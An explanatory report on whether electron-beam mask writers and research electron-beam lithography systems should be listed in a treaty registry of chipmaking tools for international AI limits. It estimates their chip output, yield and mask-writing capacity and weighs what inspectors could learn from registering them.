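# Whether electron-beam mask writers and research electron-beam systems belong in a treaty registry of chipmaking tools

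## What would a treaty registry of chipmaking tools do, and where do electron-beam tools fit?

A treaty registry of chipmaking tools would list the individual machines that can make advanced computer chips. The treaty body would keep the list, owners would report each machine's location and any move or change of ownership, and inspectors could check the entries. The idea comes from work on international limits on AI development. Training the largest AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories (fabs) can make. A government that wanted to break such a limit in secret would have to divert chips from a known fab, hide chips it already had, or equip a secret fab.

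The obvious entries in the registry are scanners, the optical machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Electron-beam tools, which draw patterns in a sensitive coating with one or more focused beams of electrons, are harder to classify. Some draw the masks that every scanner needs. Others are used in university laboratories to make experimental devices a few at a time.

### From design data to a patterned layer

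A chip is a stack of patterned layers, with transistors at the bottom and many levels of metal wiring above them. An advanced processor has dozens of these layers, and the fab repeats roughly the same cycle for each.

The cycle starts with design data, a file that describes every shape on the layer as a polygon. Scanners blur fine shapes, so engineers use software to distort the polygons in advance until the predicted image on the wafer matches the design. Other software then converts the corrected polygons into instructions for a mask writer.

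A mask begins as a blank, a flat glass plate about 15 centimetres square, coated with a thin light-absorbing film and then a layer of resist, which changes chemically where light or electrons strike it. The mask writer exposes the pattern in the resist. Technicians then wash away the exposed or unexposed parts, depending on the resist, etch the film through the gaps, strip the remaining resist, and inspect and repair the plate. In a deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanner, light passes through the finished mask. Glass absorbs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so an EUV mask is a mirror with an absorbing pattern on its face.

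Inside the scanner, lenses or mirrors shrink the mask's image, usually by a factor of four, and project it onto a resist-coated wafer. The scanner prints one field, shifts the wafer and prints the next until the wafer is full. Other machines develop the resist, etch the pattern into the material beneath, strip the resist and deposit the next material. The next layer must line up with the one below. Overlay is the accuracy of that alignment, and on an advanced chip an error of a few nanometres can ruin the device. Some features are too fine for a single exposure, especially on advanced chips made with DUV scanners, so one layer may need two or more masks.

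A scanner copies a whole field at once, and the same mask can be used for thousands of wafers. A mask writer draws the pattern piece by piece, but only once for each mask. A working fab therefore needs its scanners continuously, but it needs a mask writer only when a design is new or a mask has to be replaced. That mask writer can belong to another company in another country.

### The tools that draw

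At the energies these tools use, an electron's wavelength is much smaller than an atom, so wavelength does not limit how fine a line a beam can draw. The practical limit comes from electrons scattering in the resist and repelling one another in the beam. Drawing such fine lines is slow because the beams have to pass over every part of the pattern.

A research electron-beam system steers a single beam, often a few nanometres wide, over a small area. Physicists and engineers use it to make quantum devices, optical components and experimental transistors, where the pattern may change weekly and a mask would cost more than the experiment. Some laboratories build one by adding a pattern generator to a scanning electron microscope, which makes it hard to say exactly which machines belong in the category.

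Mask shops, the plants that make masks, need more speed. A shaped-beam writer passes a wider beam through two openings whose overlap forms a rectangle or triangle, and exposes the whole shape in one flash. Its writing time grows with the number of shapes, so heavily corrected or curved patterns take longer. A multi-beam mask writer splits one electron source into hundreds of thousands of beams, switches each on and off separately, and sweeps them across the plate. Its writing time depends on the area and hardly at all on how complicated the pattern is, which suits EUV masks.

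A direct-write production tool draws the pattern directly on the wafer, without a mask. Manufacturers have built these tools for prototypes and small runs, where the price of a set of masks outweighs the slowness of drawing each wafer separately.

Laser mask writers do the same job as electron-beam mask writers but use ultraviolet light instead of an electron beam. They draw less finely, and mask shops use them for less demanding layers, of which even an advanced chip has many. A rule that covered only electron-beam mask writers could therefore fail to cover part of an advanced chip's mask set.

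### What a registry would show

Inspectors would want to use the registry to confirm that known tools are where their owners declared them, compare a fab's output with its capacity, and notice when somebody is equipping an undeclared fab.

Nuclear inspectors have decades of practice at confirming the locations that states report. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states without nuclear weapons report the amounts and locations of their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors then count, weigh and measure it at the sites. Several US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties applied similar accounting to missiles, and a few used serial numbers so that neither side could swap a missile for a substitute. Site-by-site reporting helps even when a government lies, because one visit can expose a false entry,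 whereas an inspector would have to know many of the country's sites to disprove a national total. Scanners suit this kind of accounting because each one fills a room, carries a serial number and needs regular parts and service.

The number of scanners in a fab limits how many wafers it can finish. Suppose a fab has *N* scanners of the kind that prints its finest layers, each exposing *r* wafers an hour for *h* hours a year, and each finished wafer needs *k* passes through such a scanner. The fab can finish at most *N* × *r* × *h* / *k* wafers a year. In round figures for illustration, ten scanners at 150 wafers an hour for 8,000 hours make 12 million exposures, enough for 600,000 wafers at 20 passes each. If the fab declares 300,000, its managers have to explain the gap by maintenance, idle time or some other product.

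*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes inspecting chip plants to determine how many chips they make and whether the chips follow the agreed hardware rules. Mask writers do not appear in the formula, but research electron-beam systems could be included as a replacement for scanners, with a very small value of *r*.

An undeclared fab is the hardest case, because the registry can reveal it only indirectly, when a toolmaker has shipped a machine that no declared site holds. Such a fab should at least leave a large trail of equipment purchases. McGuire (2025), in testimony on export controls, put manufacturing equipment at 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an advanced fab. Wasil and colleagues list local chip manufacture as a way around customs monitoring, and a record of tools would help close that gap.

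Nuclear safeguards provide a precedent for monitoring equipment as well as material. In the early 1990s Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons with the help of secret facilities, and the IAEA responded with stricter agreements, the Additional Protocols. According to Baker, these require states to report on the manufacture of relevant equipment, such as centrifuges, even at plants that hold no nuclear material. Purchases can also reveal a secret project. Syria told inspectors that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration.

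The same history is a reason not to expect too much from a list. Under its older agreements, the IAEA concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. It still relies heavily on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look. A tool registry would likewise produce discrepancies, and someone with the right to visit the site would have to resolve them.

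When states must declare their equipment, finding an undeclared item can be evidence of a violation. For an undeclared nuclear facility that evidence is strong, because states rarely have a peaceful reason to hide one. The same reasoning applies well to an undeclared EUV scanner, but poorly to a twenty-year-old research system, which may be undeclared only because a university forgot to send in a form.

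### No such treaty is in force

As of late November 2026, no treaty limiting AI development is in force, so no treaty registry of chipmaking tools exists. The two leading AI powers have come closest with a set of talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September to open a dialogue that would meet by November. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither the dialogue nor the channel gives anyone the right to enter a chip factory.

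After the summit, Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

In September, 22 political leaders signed a declaration asking the United Nations to consider a body, modeled on the IAEA, that could set standards and verify compliance. Neither the United States nor China signed it, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026).

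### Which tools the proposals name

The published proposals focus mainly on chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a registry of state-of-the-art chips, each with a unique identifier, which could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking the declared uses of chips and making sure that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that hardware is the natural place to apply controls because it is a physical asset, unlike data and algorithms.

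All of this starts with chips that already exist. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that chips could instead be monitored from the fabrication plant onward. They include tracking the chip supply chain among the preparations that have to start early.

The draft treaty published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presumes approval for sales of chips between members but not for sales of manufacturing equipment, and it allows no sales of either to non-members. The notes to Article VI justify the stricter treatment of equipment on the grounds that a fab can make chips for many years, whereas an AI chip is useful for only a few. A country could join the treaty, build a chip industry with other members' equipment and then withdraw.

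The notes also explain that monitoring looks feasible because production is concentrated in a few companies and plants. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process that probably only two or three plants support. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners. CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* dates EUV research back to the 1980s, so rivals would find it hard to catch up quickly. The notes suggest monitoring the production of high-bandwidth memory and logic chips and the later assembly steps, "along with key inputs such as EUV lithography machines", but they don't mention masks or electron-beam tools.

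EUV machines are the standard example elsewhere too. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes restricting them and silicon wafers, along with surveillance for new fabs and inspections of existing ones. However, a registry that covered only EUV machines would leave a large gap. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes Chinese chipmakers acquiring and repurposing older DUV immersion scanners after losing access to EUV. The registry would have to include those scanners as well.

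Some proposals do include masks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes control of chipmaking inputs as the most upstream point of enforcement, and the inputs it names include EUV machines, masks and high-purity wafers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists EUV masks and mask blanks, along with the scanners, among the items to track. A treaty body that tracks masks has some reason to ask who can draw them. A mask is a plate that one person can carry, while a production mask writer is a large installation, so the writer may well be easier to track.

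The answer depends heavily on how small an operation the treaty needs to catch. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that, outside monitored facilities, no one may gather more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It also notes that frontier development takes thousands of chips. Slow tools hardly seem a threat if the treaty only needs to catch operations of that size, but the question is more open if a few dozen chips matter.

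*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because such a plant would have to be too large and complex. As the threshold for regulated computing falls, smaller and simpler plants would be enough, and tracking equipment alongside chips would become more useful. The argument is about fabs in general, but it bears on any tool whose slowness is the main reason to leave it out of a registry.

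Mask writers and research electron-beam systems raise separate questions for a registry. Mask writers don't make AI chips, but optical fabs depend on the masks they produce. The case for registering them depends on whether an inspector could learn something about a fab from their locations and work that isn't in its scanner entries, and on whether multi-beam technology could be adapted to pattern wafers. Research systems can already pattern a chip without a mask or scanner, so whether they belong in the registry depends first on how many AI chips one system could make in a year.

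## How many AI chips could a research electron-beam system make?

A research electron-beam system can draw any layer of a chip if it has enough time. The resist needs a certain charge on every square centimetre of the pattern, and the beam current sets how fast that charge arrives. Greibe (2015), in *E-beam Lithography @ DTU Danchip*, a training lecture from a Danish university cleanroom, gives the resulting writing time as

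*t* = *Q* × *A* / *i*

where *Q* is the dose in coulombs per square centimetre, *A* is the area the beam exposes and *i* is the current in amperes, or coulombs per second. In Greibe's example, a line 100 nanometres wide and 1 millimetre long takes 0.15 seconds, at a dose of 300 microcoulombs per square centimetre and a current of 2 nanoamperes. That sounds quick, but a large processor has many kilometres of wiring, and one kilometre of this line would take about 42 hours.

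The beam also spends some of its time not drawing. It can swing across only a small square, 1 millimetre on a side in Greibe's machine, before a motorised stage has to move the wafer. A wafer 300 millimetres across has about 70,000 of these squares. The beam drifts too, by up to 60 nanometres an hour in the fast mode of the machine in Purdue University's *JEOL JBX-8100FS E-Beam Writer* and up to 10 in its fine mode. The machine in University of Pittsburgh's *Electron Beam Lithography System* therefore recalibrates its beam and alignment every ten minutes. With *m* stage moves of *a* seconds each and *c* calibrations of *b* seconds each, the full time is

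*T* = *Q* × *A* / *i* + *m* × *a* + *c* × *b*

For a whole wafer, the first term is by far the largest. An operator could reduce it by raising the current or using a resist that needs a lower dose, but physical limits restrict both options.

### Why more current means a blurrier beam

Electrons repel one another, and packing more of them into the beam makes the repulsion stronger. *Coulomb interactions in particle-beam systems* (Stickel, 1995) distinguishes two effects of this repulsion. The average push of all the electrons spreads the beam evenly, and adjusting a lens can compensate for it. Chance encounters between individual electrons also knock each one slightly off course in a random direction, which no lens can correct. Stickel described this random blur as the underlying reason direct write failed to become a viable way to manufacture chips.

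*Space-Charge Effects in Projection Electron-Beam Lithography* reports that the measured blur in a prototype built for chip production rose with current to the power 1.03 ± 0.16, so doubling the current roughly doubled the blur. Research systems focus electrons into a single fine spot and the prototype did not, so the exponent for research systems may not be exactly the same.

Laboratories face the same trade-off whenever they set up a job. The University of Minnesota's *Spot Size Guide* lists theoretical beam widths of 5 nanometres at 2 nanoamperes, 9 nanometres at 10 nanoamperes and 40 nanometres at 100 nanoamperes. It recommends moving the beam in steps of about half its width and making the smallest feature at least four or five steps wide. At 100 nanoamperes, the steps are therefore about 20 nanometres and the smallest well-drawn feature is 80 to 100 nanometres wide. EUV scanners print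 13-nanometre features, according to LaPedus's *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*.

### Why a lower dose leaves random errors

Electrons arrive at random, so if a spot receives *n* electrons on average, the actual number typically varies by about the square root of *n*. Greibe's lecture compares two resists, one needing 20 microcoulombs per square centimetre and the other 300. A spot 5 nanometres across receives about 25 electrons in the first resist and 368 in the second, so the typical random error is 20 percent in the first and 5 percent in the second.

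*MAPPER* (Slot, Wieland and colleagues) describes how a Dutch company set the dose for a direct-write production tool. The company wanted random variation to stay within 5 percent at three standard deviations, which takes about 4,000 electrons in each 45-nanometre square, or 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre. A 15-nanometre square has a ninth of the area, so at the same dose it would receive about 440 electrons and vary by 14 percent by the same measure. Getting back to 4,000 electrons would take 270 microcoulombs per square centimetre. Finer features therefore need both a higher dose and a lower current.

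Real jobs can be much slower than this. In Georgia Tech's *Dots on the Fly*, a beam of 0.6 nanoamperes drew dots 10 nanometres wide, spaced 40 nanometres apart, at a local dose of about 5,000 microcoulombs per square centimetre. Covering a 300 mm wafer with that array would take 19 years.

The electronics that steer the beam impose another limit. The machine in JEOL USA's *JBX-A9 Series Electron Beam Lithography System* can place at most 200 million spots a second. With steps of 5 nanometres, half the area of a 300 mm wafer contains 1.4 × 10¹⁵ spots, which would take 82 days to write at that rate. A brighter beam or a more sensitive resist would not shorten this time.

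### One tool, one year

One research electron-beam system running all year could finish about nine 300 mm wafers, or roughly 500 large dies (the individual chips cut from a wafer) before any losses. This round-number estimate assumes ten electron-beam layers per wafer, a pattern covering half of the wafer's 707 square centimetres, a dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre and a current of 100 nanoamperes, which is high for fine work. Each layer then needs 0.035 coulombs, which the beam takes about 98 hours to deliver, so ten layers take about 41 days.

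The example leaves out overheads such as stage moves and calibrations. If each move took a tenth of a second and each calibration a minute, the moves would add two hours to a layer and the calibrations about ten hours. The example also assumes that ten layers are enough, but an advanced processor has dozens.

Published figures can replace the assumed ones. Slot and colleagues count 69 full fields of 26 by 33 millimetres on a 300 mm wafer. A full field is the largest die an ordinary scanner can print in one exposure, so 69 is a fair count for big AI chips. Using it raises the example's output to about 615 dies. The JEOL JBX-A9 accepts 300 mm wafers and has a maximum current of 400 nanoamperes. The table combines that current with the doses for Greibe's two resists. Its feature sizes are based on the assumption that the beam widths in Minnesota's guide apply to the JEOL machine and keep growing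 in proportion to the current.

| Setting | Dose (µC/cm²) | Current (nA) | Smallest well-drawn feature | Time for one layer | Large dies a year, ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-number example | 100 | 100 | 80–100 nm | 98 hours | 615 |
| JEOL, full current, slow resist | 300 | 400 | 300–400 nm | 74 hours | 820 |
| JEOL, full current, fast resist | 20 | 400 | 300–400 nm | 5 hours | 12,300 |
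| JEOL, fine beam, slow resist | 300 | 10 | about 20 nm | 123 days | 20 |

The 12,300 dies would have features about 400 nanometres wide, roughly the size chipmakers used in the mid-1990s. A feature that wide takes up 400 times the area of one 20 nanometres wide, so all 12,300 dies together would hold about as much circuitry as 31 dies with 20-nanometre features. The last row is the relevant one for a modern AI chip. At that rate, the system would make about 20 dies a year and take more than three years to finish its first wafer.

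Using machines from other makers doesn't change the estimate much. Raith, a German manufacturer, gives a maximum beam current of 350 nanoamperes for its EBPG system, slightly below JEOL's figure. Bar-Ilan University lists 100 nanoamperes for its Elionix system, which takes wafers of up to 8 inches (200 mm). Purdue's JEOL machine also accepts 200 mm wafers, but it can write only a 150 mm square on them.

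A scanner is much faster. ASML's main EUV model, the NXE:3800E, processes 220 wafers an hour, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. The newer high-NA EUV scanner, which prints finer features, processes 175 (van Gerven, 2025, *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner*). The research system in the round-number example processes about 0.01 wafers an hour, which is *r* in the formula for a fab's capacity. It would need two and a half years to expose one layer on the 220 wafers that the NXE:3800E exposes in an hour. With the fine beam, it would need 74 years.

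Combining the beam with optical tools has limited benefit. Pfeiffer (2010), in *Direct write electron beam lithography*, recounts that IBM did this successfully in the 1970s, using shaped beams on some layers and optical lithography on others to produce many different designs quickly. As features shrank, repulsion between electrons limited the current and the shaped beams fell behind. A hidden plant that copied IBM's approach would also need scanners, which would already be in the registry.

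### Compared with a large AI cluster

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2, the most powerful AI data centre of 2026, at 1.4 million H100 equivalents. This unit measures computing performance relative to Nvidia's H100 chip, not the number of chips. The leading data centres of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100 equivalents.

If every die from the research system worked and matched an H100, one system making 615 dies a year would need about 160 years to equip a leading data centre of 2024 and about 2,300 years to equip Colossus 2. With a fine beam, at 20 dies a year, it would need about 5,000 and 70,000 years. A government could divide the work among many systems, but equipping the 2024 data centre in one year would take about 5,000 fine-beam systems, and the makers would be unlikely to miss an order that large.

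Smaller clusters also need more chips than a research electron-beam system could make. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is close to 100,000 H100 equivalents.

A fine-beam system could in principle draw 20 dies in a year, which would matter more under a treaty as strict as the proposal to allow only 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. However, most of those dies would not work, and someone who wanted that many chips would find it far easier to smuggle them or hide chips they already had than to spend years drawing them.

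### What else the laboratory would need

An exposed wafer only has a pattern in its resist. Turning that into a working processor takes the rest of a chip factory, and one of the hardest parts to reproduce is accurate alignment between layers, known as overlay. Raith claims an overlay error of 5 nanometres or less for the EBPG, and JEOL USA gives 9 nanometres for the JBX-A9. The Elionix ELS G-100 at the Wisconsin Centers for Nanoscale Technology achieves better than 20 nanometres within a small field (*Elionix ELS G-100 Electron Beam Lithography*). Raaijmakers (2021) reported 1 nanometre for an ASML immersion scanner that processes 295 wafers an hour.

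An overlay error of 5 nanometres may be harmless in an experimental device designed with wide margins. In a processor with 20-nanometre features, the same error is a quarter of the width of a contact between two layers, and a fault in any one of its billions of contacts can matter.

Research systems also have to join neighbouring squares within the same layer. A die of 26 by 33 millimetres spans 858 1-millimetre squares, and wires have to continue across the squares' edges. The makers specify joining errors of up to 8 nanometres for the Raith system and 9 for the JEOL. A scanner prints the whole die from a single image, so the die has no such seams.

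Engineers also have to tune the etching, deposition and polishing steps to one another, because a slightly thicker film or faster etch changes the width of the finished wire. A fab keeps the settings stable over thousands of wafers and constantly measures the results. University cleanrooms usually share machines among many projects, and one user's materials can contaminate the next user's sample. That is acceptable when researchers need only a few good devices for a paper.

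Yield, the share of dies that work, suffers most. A common first estimate is

*Y* = e^(−*D* × *S*)

where *D* is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and *S* is the die's area in square centimetres. The largest dies have an area of 8.58 square centimetres. With 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre, about 42 percent of them work. With one defect per square centimetre, only about one in 5,000 does, and the 615 dies of the round-number example would probably include no working chip at all. These defect densities are illustrative, but a laboratory would have to perform extremely well to avoid the problem.

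Designers can add spare circuits, so that a die survives a few defects, or split the processor into smaller dies. These changes can increase the share of dies that work, but they don't make the beam write faster. At one defect per square centimetre, a die of 1 square centimetre has a 37 percent chance of working. It would hold only about an eighth of the processor's circuitry, and the manufacturer would still have to connect the dies and supply them with memory.

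### Could research systems help a hidden programme in other ways?

The better argument for registering research systems is that a hidden programme could use them to develop the transistors, materials and manufacturing steps it would need before it could run a fab. That work requires only a few devices at a time, so the slowness that rules out production hardly matters. Exposing half of a 1-square-millimetre test area takes about 12 minutes with a 2-nanoampere beam and the slow resist. Engineers could then test the devices, change the design and draw the next version without waiting for a new mask or using a scanner.

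Some buyers want electron-beam tools for roughly this purpose. LaPedus reports that National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan has ordered a direct-write tool with many small electron columns, partly for joint projects with chipmakers. David Lam, chief executive of Multibeam, which makes the tool, said the university was pioneering processes that can move quickly into production.

China has a similar case in Xizhi, an electron-beam machine that the Hangzhou city government announced as the country's first commercial model. Officials claimed a line width of 8 nanometres. In *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, the Washington think tank CSIS considers the machine unsuited to the high-volume production that advanced AI needs, and warns that local governments tend to exaggerate such achievements. But CSIS also calls Xizhi a genuine step for domestic research, because it gives leading Chinese institutions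 a kind of tool that export controls had kept from them.

The objection is serious despite the low output figures, because a research system could speed up the development of a better transistor even if it never made a complete processor. But manufacturing also depends on printing masks accurately, aligning thousands of wafers and finding the causes of rare defects, and engineers learn much of that on production equipment. A programme that reached the manufacturing stage would need scanners or a much faster way to write directly on wafers.

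Even if research systems contribute a lot, inspectors can learn little about how much from the systems' locations. An inspector might confirm that a JEOL system is still in the basement of a physics department, but the registry entry would look the same whether the department had spent the year on optical components or on transistors for a secret fab. Counting the systems wouldn't help much either, because a good team may need only one, and even ten may produce nothing useful. The valuable result is a set of measurements and process instructions, which the team could send out as a file without moving the tool.

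To judge how much a research system had contributed to a chip programme, inspectors would have to examine the patterns, the samples and the people who used the results. That would be far more intrusive than checking an address, and it would subject a great deal of ordinary science to inspection. A change of location could occasionally be informative. If a system moved from a university to a military site with no declared research, for example, inspectors would have a reason to ask for a visit, but they still couldn't tell from the registry how far the programme had got.

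## What would registering mask writers reveal about optical chipmaking?

An optical fab can run without a research electron-beam system, but it can't start making chips to a new design until a mask writer somewhere has drawn the masks. Tekscend Photomask, a Japanese company that makes masks for many chipmakers, told investors "no masks, no chips", according to Semiconductor Engineering's *eBeam Initiative At SPIE ALP 2026* (2026).

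This dependence is the main argument for registering mask writers. If a toolmaker had shipped a mask writer that no declared site held, inspectors would have good reason to suspect a secret mask shop, because a production mask writer has few other uses. They could also compare the number of masks a declared shop can write with the number it delivered. How much either check would reveal about chipmaking depends on which masks need these machines and how many wafers each mask can print.

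### Making a mask

The work begins with data preparation. The most thorough way to correct a design for the scanner's blurring is inverse lithography, which works backwards from the desired wafer pattern to the mask that would produce it. According to *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*, the results are often curved shapes that look nothing like the original drawing, and computing them now takes much longer than writing the mask. NVIDIA estimates that computing a typical mask set takes 30 million processor hours or more, or about a month on 40,000 processors.

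A shaped-beam writer needs its final instructions as a list of rectangles and triangles, while a multi-beam writer needs them as a grid of tiny squares with a dose for each. The software also has to allow for electrons that scatter inside the plate and partly expose neighbouring shapes.

Writing the pattern usually takes hours, after which technicians develop and etch the plate. A defect would appear on every wafer the mask prints, so the shop inspects the plate closely. Inspection machines compare the pattern with the design data, or compare parts of the plate that should be identical. Repair tools can then remove excess material with a focused beam of electrons or ions. Electron-beam repair tools don't draw patterns in resist, so a carefully worded registry rule would leave them out. If a plate can't be repaired, the shop has to start again with a new blank.

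Glen Scheid, operations manager of memory maker Micron's mask shop, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Luminary Panel Sees Multi-Beam Mask Writers And Curvilinear Masks Key To 193i* (2024) that shops inspect each mask several times, so sales of inspection machines follow sales of mask writers. A secret mask shop would need both, and an unexplained order for either could expose it.

### Which masks need which writer

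The best production figures come from the eBeam Initiative, an industry group that promotes electron-beam technology and ran a yearly survey of mask makers in the late 2010s. Respondents to its 2018 survey had written 74 percent of their masks with lasers. *2019 Mask makers' survey conducted by the eBeam Initiative* (Fujimura and Willis, 2019) reported that shaped-beam writers had produced 30 percent of nearly 600,000 masks, taking an average of 8.64 hours each. In the 2020 survey, ten mask makers reported about 559,000 masks. Multi-beam writers had produced more than twice as many masks as the year before, with an average writing time of 12.14 hours.

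These figures are old, and multi-beam writing has probably grown a good deal since. The group's more recent surveys collect opinions instead of production counts. In the eBeam Initiative (2025) survey, 88 percent of respondents expected purchases of multi-beam writers to increase over the following three years.

EUV masks account for much of the demand for multi-beam mask writers. *12th eBeam initiative survey reports semiconductor industry luminaries are confident in high-NA* (Fujimura and Willis, 2024) reports that 95 percent of respondents in 2023 agreed that EUV masks need multi-beam writers. Aki Fujimura, whose company manages the eBeam Initiative, said in 2022 that multi-beam writers were producing all EUV masks for production use, according to Semiconductor Digest. The Initiative's members include companies that make these writers, so its surveys are hardly neutral. But Scheid, whose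 employer makes chips, also said in 2024 that mask shops write EUV masks with multi-beam machines.

The main reason is the time it takes to write a mask. Scheid described "run away write times" on shaped-beam writers as a classic problem. The finest features also require a resist that needs a high dose. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key* (2025), Chan-Uk Jeon, Tekscend's chief technology officer, said that today's multi-beam writers can draw 15-nanometre mask features with the latest resists, but that the exposure takes a long time.

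A shaped-beam writer could probably still draw many EUV masks if its owner were willing to wait. A commercial shop couldn't profitably tie up a machine for that long, but a secret programme that needs one set of masks might accept the delay. If the registry listed only multi-beam writers, such a programme could use a shaped-beam writer that wasn't registered.

Multi-beam writers matter for DUV scanners too. Mike Hadsell, Tekscend's chief operating officer, told the Initiative this year that curved mask shapes extend the life of DUV equipment and give chipmakers advanced capability without the investment in EUV. A participant in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* explains that these shapes sometimes let a fab print a layer in one exposure instead of several, which reduces the number of masks. An undeclared fab with older scanners could therefore benefit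 considerably from a modern mask writer.

Laser writers make most of the remaining masks and may take over some of the work that shaped-beam writers do now. Many older mask tools are reaching the end of their lives. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*, lithography consultant Harry Levinson gave $20 million as an example of the price of a replacement. Naoya Hayashi of Dai Nippon Printing, another Japanese mask maker, said in 2024 that advanced laser writers might cover the range of the old shaped-beam machines, although matching their results was complicated.

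An electron-beam registry would therefore miss most masks, including many of those for older generations of chips. This is less of a problem for advanced AI chips, because a fab can't finish one without its finest layers, and lasers can't draw the masks for those layers. The gap would matter more if the treaty also restricted older chips.

Some machines do more than write masks. Vistec, a German toolmaker, recently installed a shaped-beam system at the University of Tokyo that can both make masks and write directly on wafers, according to 蕃新聞's *Vistec於2026年EMLC研討會上展現電子束微影製程在光子學及先進半導體應用領域的發展動能* (2026), a company announcement in Chinese. A rule that covered only mask shops, or one that exempted all universities, would leave this system out.

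### How many mask sets one writer can make

An advanced chip needs about 80 masks. Tom's Hardware's *New chip crunch looming?* gives 70 to 80 as common for the latest manufacturing processes and cites Nvidia for a count of 89 for the H100. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* estimates the counts for several TSMC processes by measuring the bars in a company chart and assuming that the 16 nm process needs around 60. (Names such as "5 nm" identify a generation of technology and no longer measure any particular feature.)

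If one multi-beam writer runs every hour of the year and takes 12.14 hours per mask, it writes about 720 masks. The table shows that total divided by the number of masks in each set.

| Chip or process | Masks in a set | Full sets a year from one writer |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC 16 nm | 60 | 12 |
| TSMC 10 nm | 78 | 9 |
| TSMC 7 nm | 87 | 8 |
| TSMC 5 nm | 81 | 9 |
| TSMC 5 nm, if made without EUV | 115 | 6 |
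| Nvidia H100 | 89 | 8 |

If a set has roughly 80 masks, the writer finishes about nine sets a year, or one every 40 days. Maintenance and failed plates would reduce the number of sets. In the 2020 survey, 91 percent of EUV masks passed, up from 74 percent the year before.

In practice the number could be much higher, because a mask shop would use its multi-beam writer only for the masks that need it. Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology* gives over 20 EUV layers for TSMC's 3 nm process. TrendForce reports 20 for Samsung's 3 nm process and the high twenties for its 2 nm process. Twenty masks at 12.14 hours each take about ten days, so one writer could draw the EUV masks for 36 designs a year while other machines wrote the rest.

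A programme without EUV would need more masks. *EUV Ecosystem Expansion into DRAM Manufacturing* (Snyder, Light and Niroomand, 2021) describes one EUV layer in a memory chip replacing five masks for DUV immersion scanners. But a single shaped-beam writer would need only about six weeks to write even the 115-mask set in the table, at the 2019 average of 8.64 hours per mask. The finest masks would probably take longer, but a secret programme could still have the whole set within a few months.

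### Designs are easier to track than volume

A mask shop's workload depends mostly on how many designs its customers have, and only loosely on how many chips they make. If each design needs 80 masks, a fab that makes 300,000 wafers of a single design needs 80 masks plus replacements, while a fab that makes 1,000 wafers each of 50 designs needs 4,000 masks for a sixth as many wafers. In 2024, Levinson similarly listed the growth of application-specific chips among the reasons for rising mask sales.

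A hidden AI programme would be much more like the first fab. It would make as many copies as possible of one good processor, so it would use a mask writer very little.

It would need few wafers, based on the earlier yield figures. Each wafer holds 69 large dies, of which 42 percent work, giving about 29 chips. If every chip matched an H100, about 3,500 wafers would supply the 100,000 H100 equivalents in a leading data centre of mid-2024. Even if only one die in ten worked, 14,500 wafers would be enough.

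One set of masks can print far more than that. Scheid said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Luminary Panel Sees Progress In EUV Pellicle Adoption As Critical For EUV* that Micron gets hundreds of thousands of wafers from a DUV immersion mask.

EUV masks wear out faster than DUV masks. Fabs protect DUV masks from dust with a thin transparent membrane called a pellicle, but EUV pellicles absorb some of the light and don't last long, so many fabs do without them. Particles then land on the mask, and each cleaning damages it slightly. Chen, in *Mask Contamination*, assumes one cleaning every 20,000 wafers and a life of ten cleanings, or about 200,000 wafers. A mask in continuous use would need its first cleaning after two weeks, and Chen expects a busy fab to replace an EUV mask twice a year. He cites an estimate that optical masks last five times as long.

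TSMC expected the life of its EUV masks to roughly match that of DUV masks during 2021, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Manufacturing Update*. But in 2025 Levinson still gave short mask life as a reason for the growing production of EUV masks. A hidden programme could manage either way, because on Chen's figures it could print the 3,500 wafers before its EUV masks needed their first cleaning.

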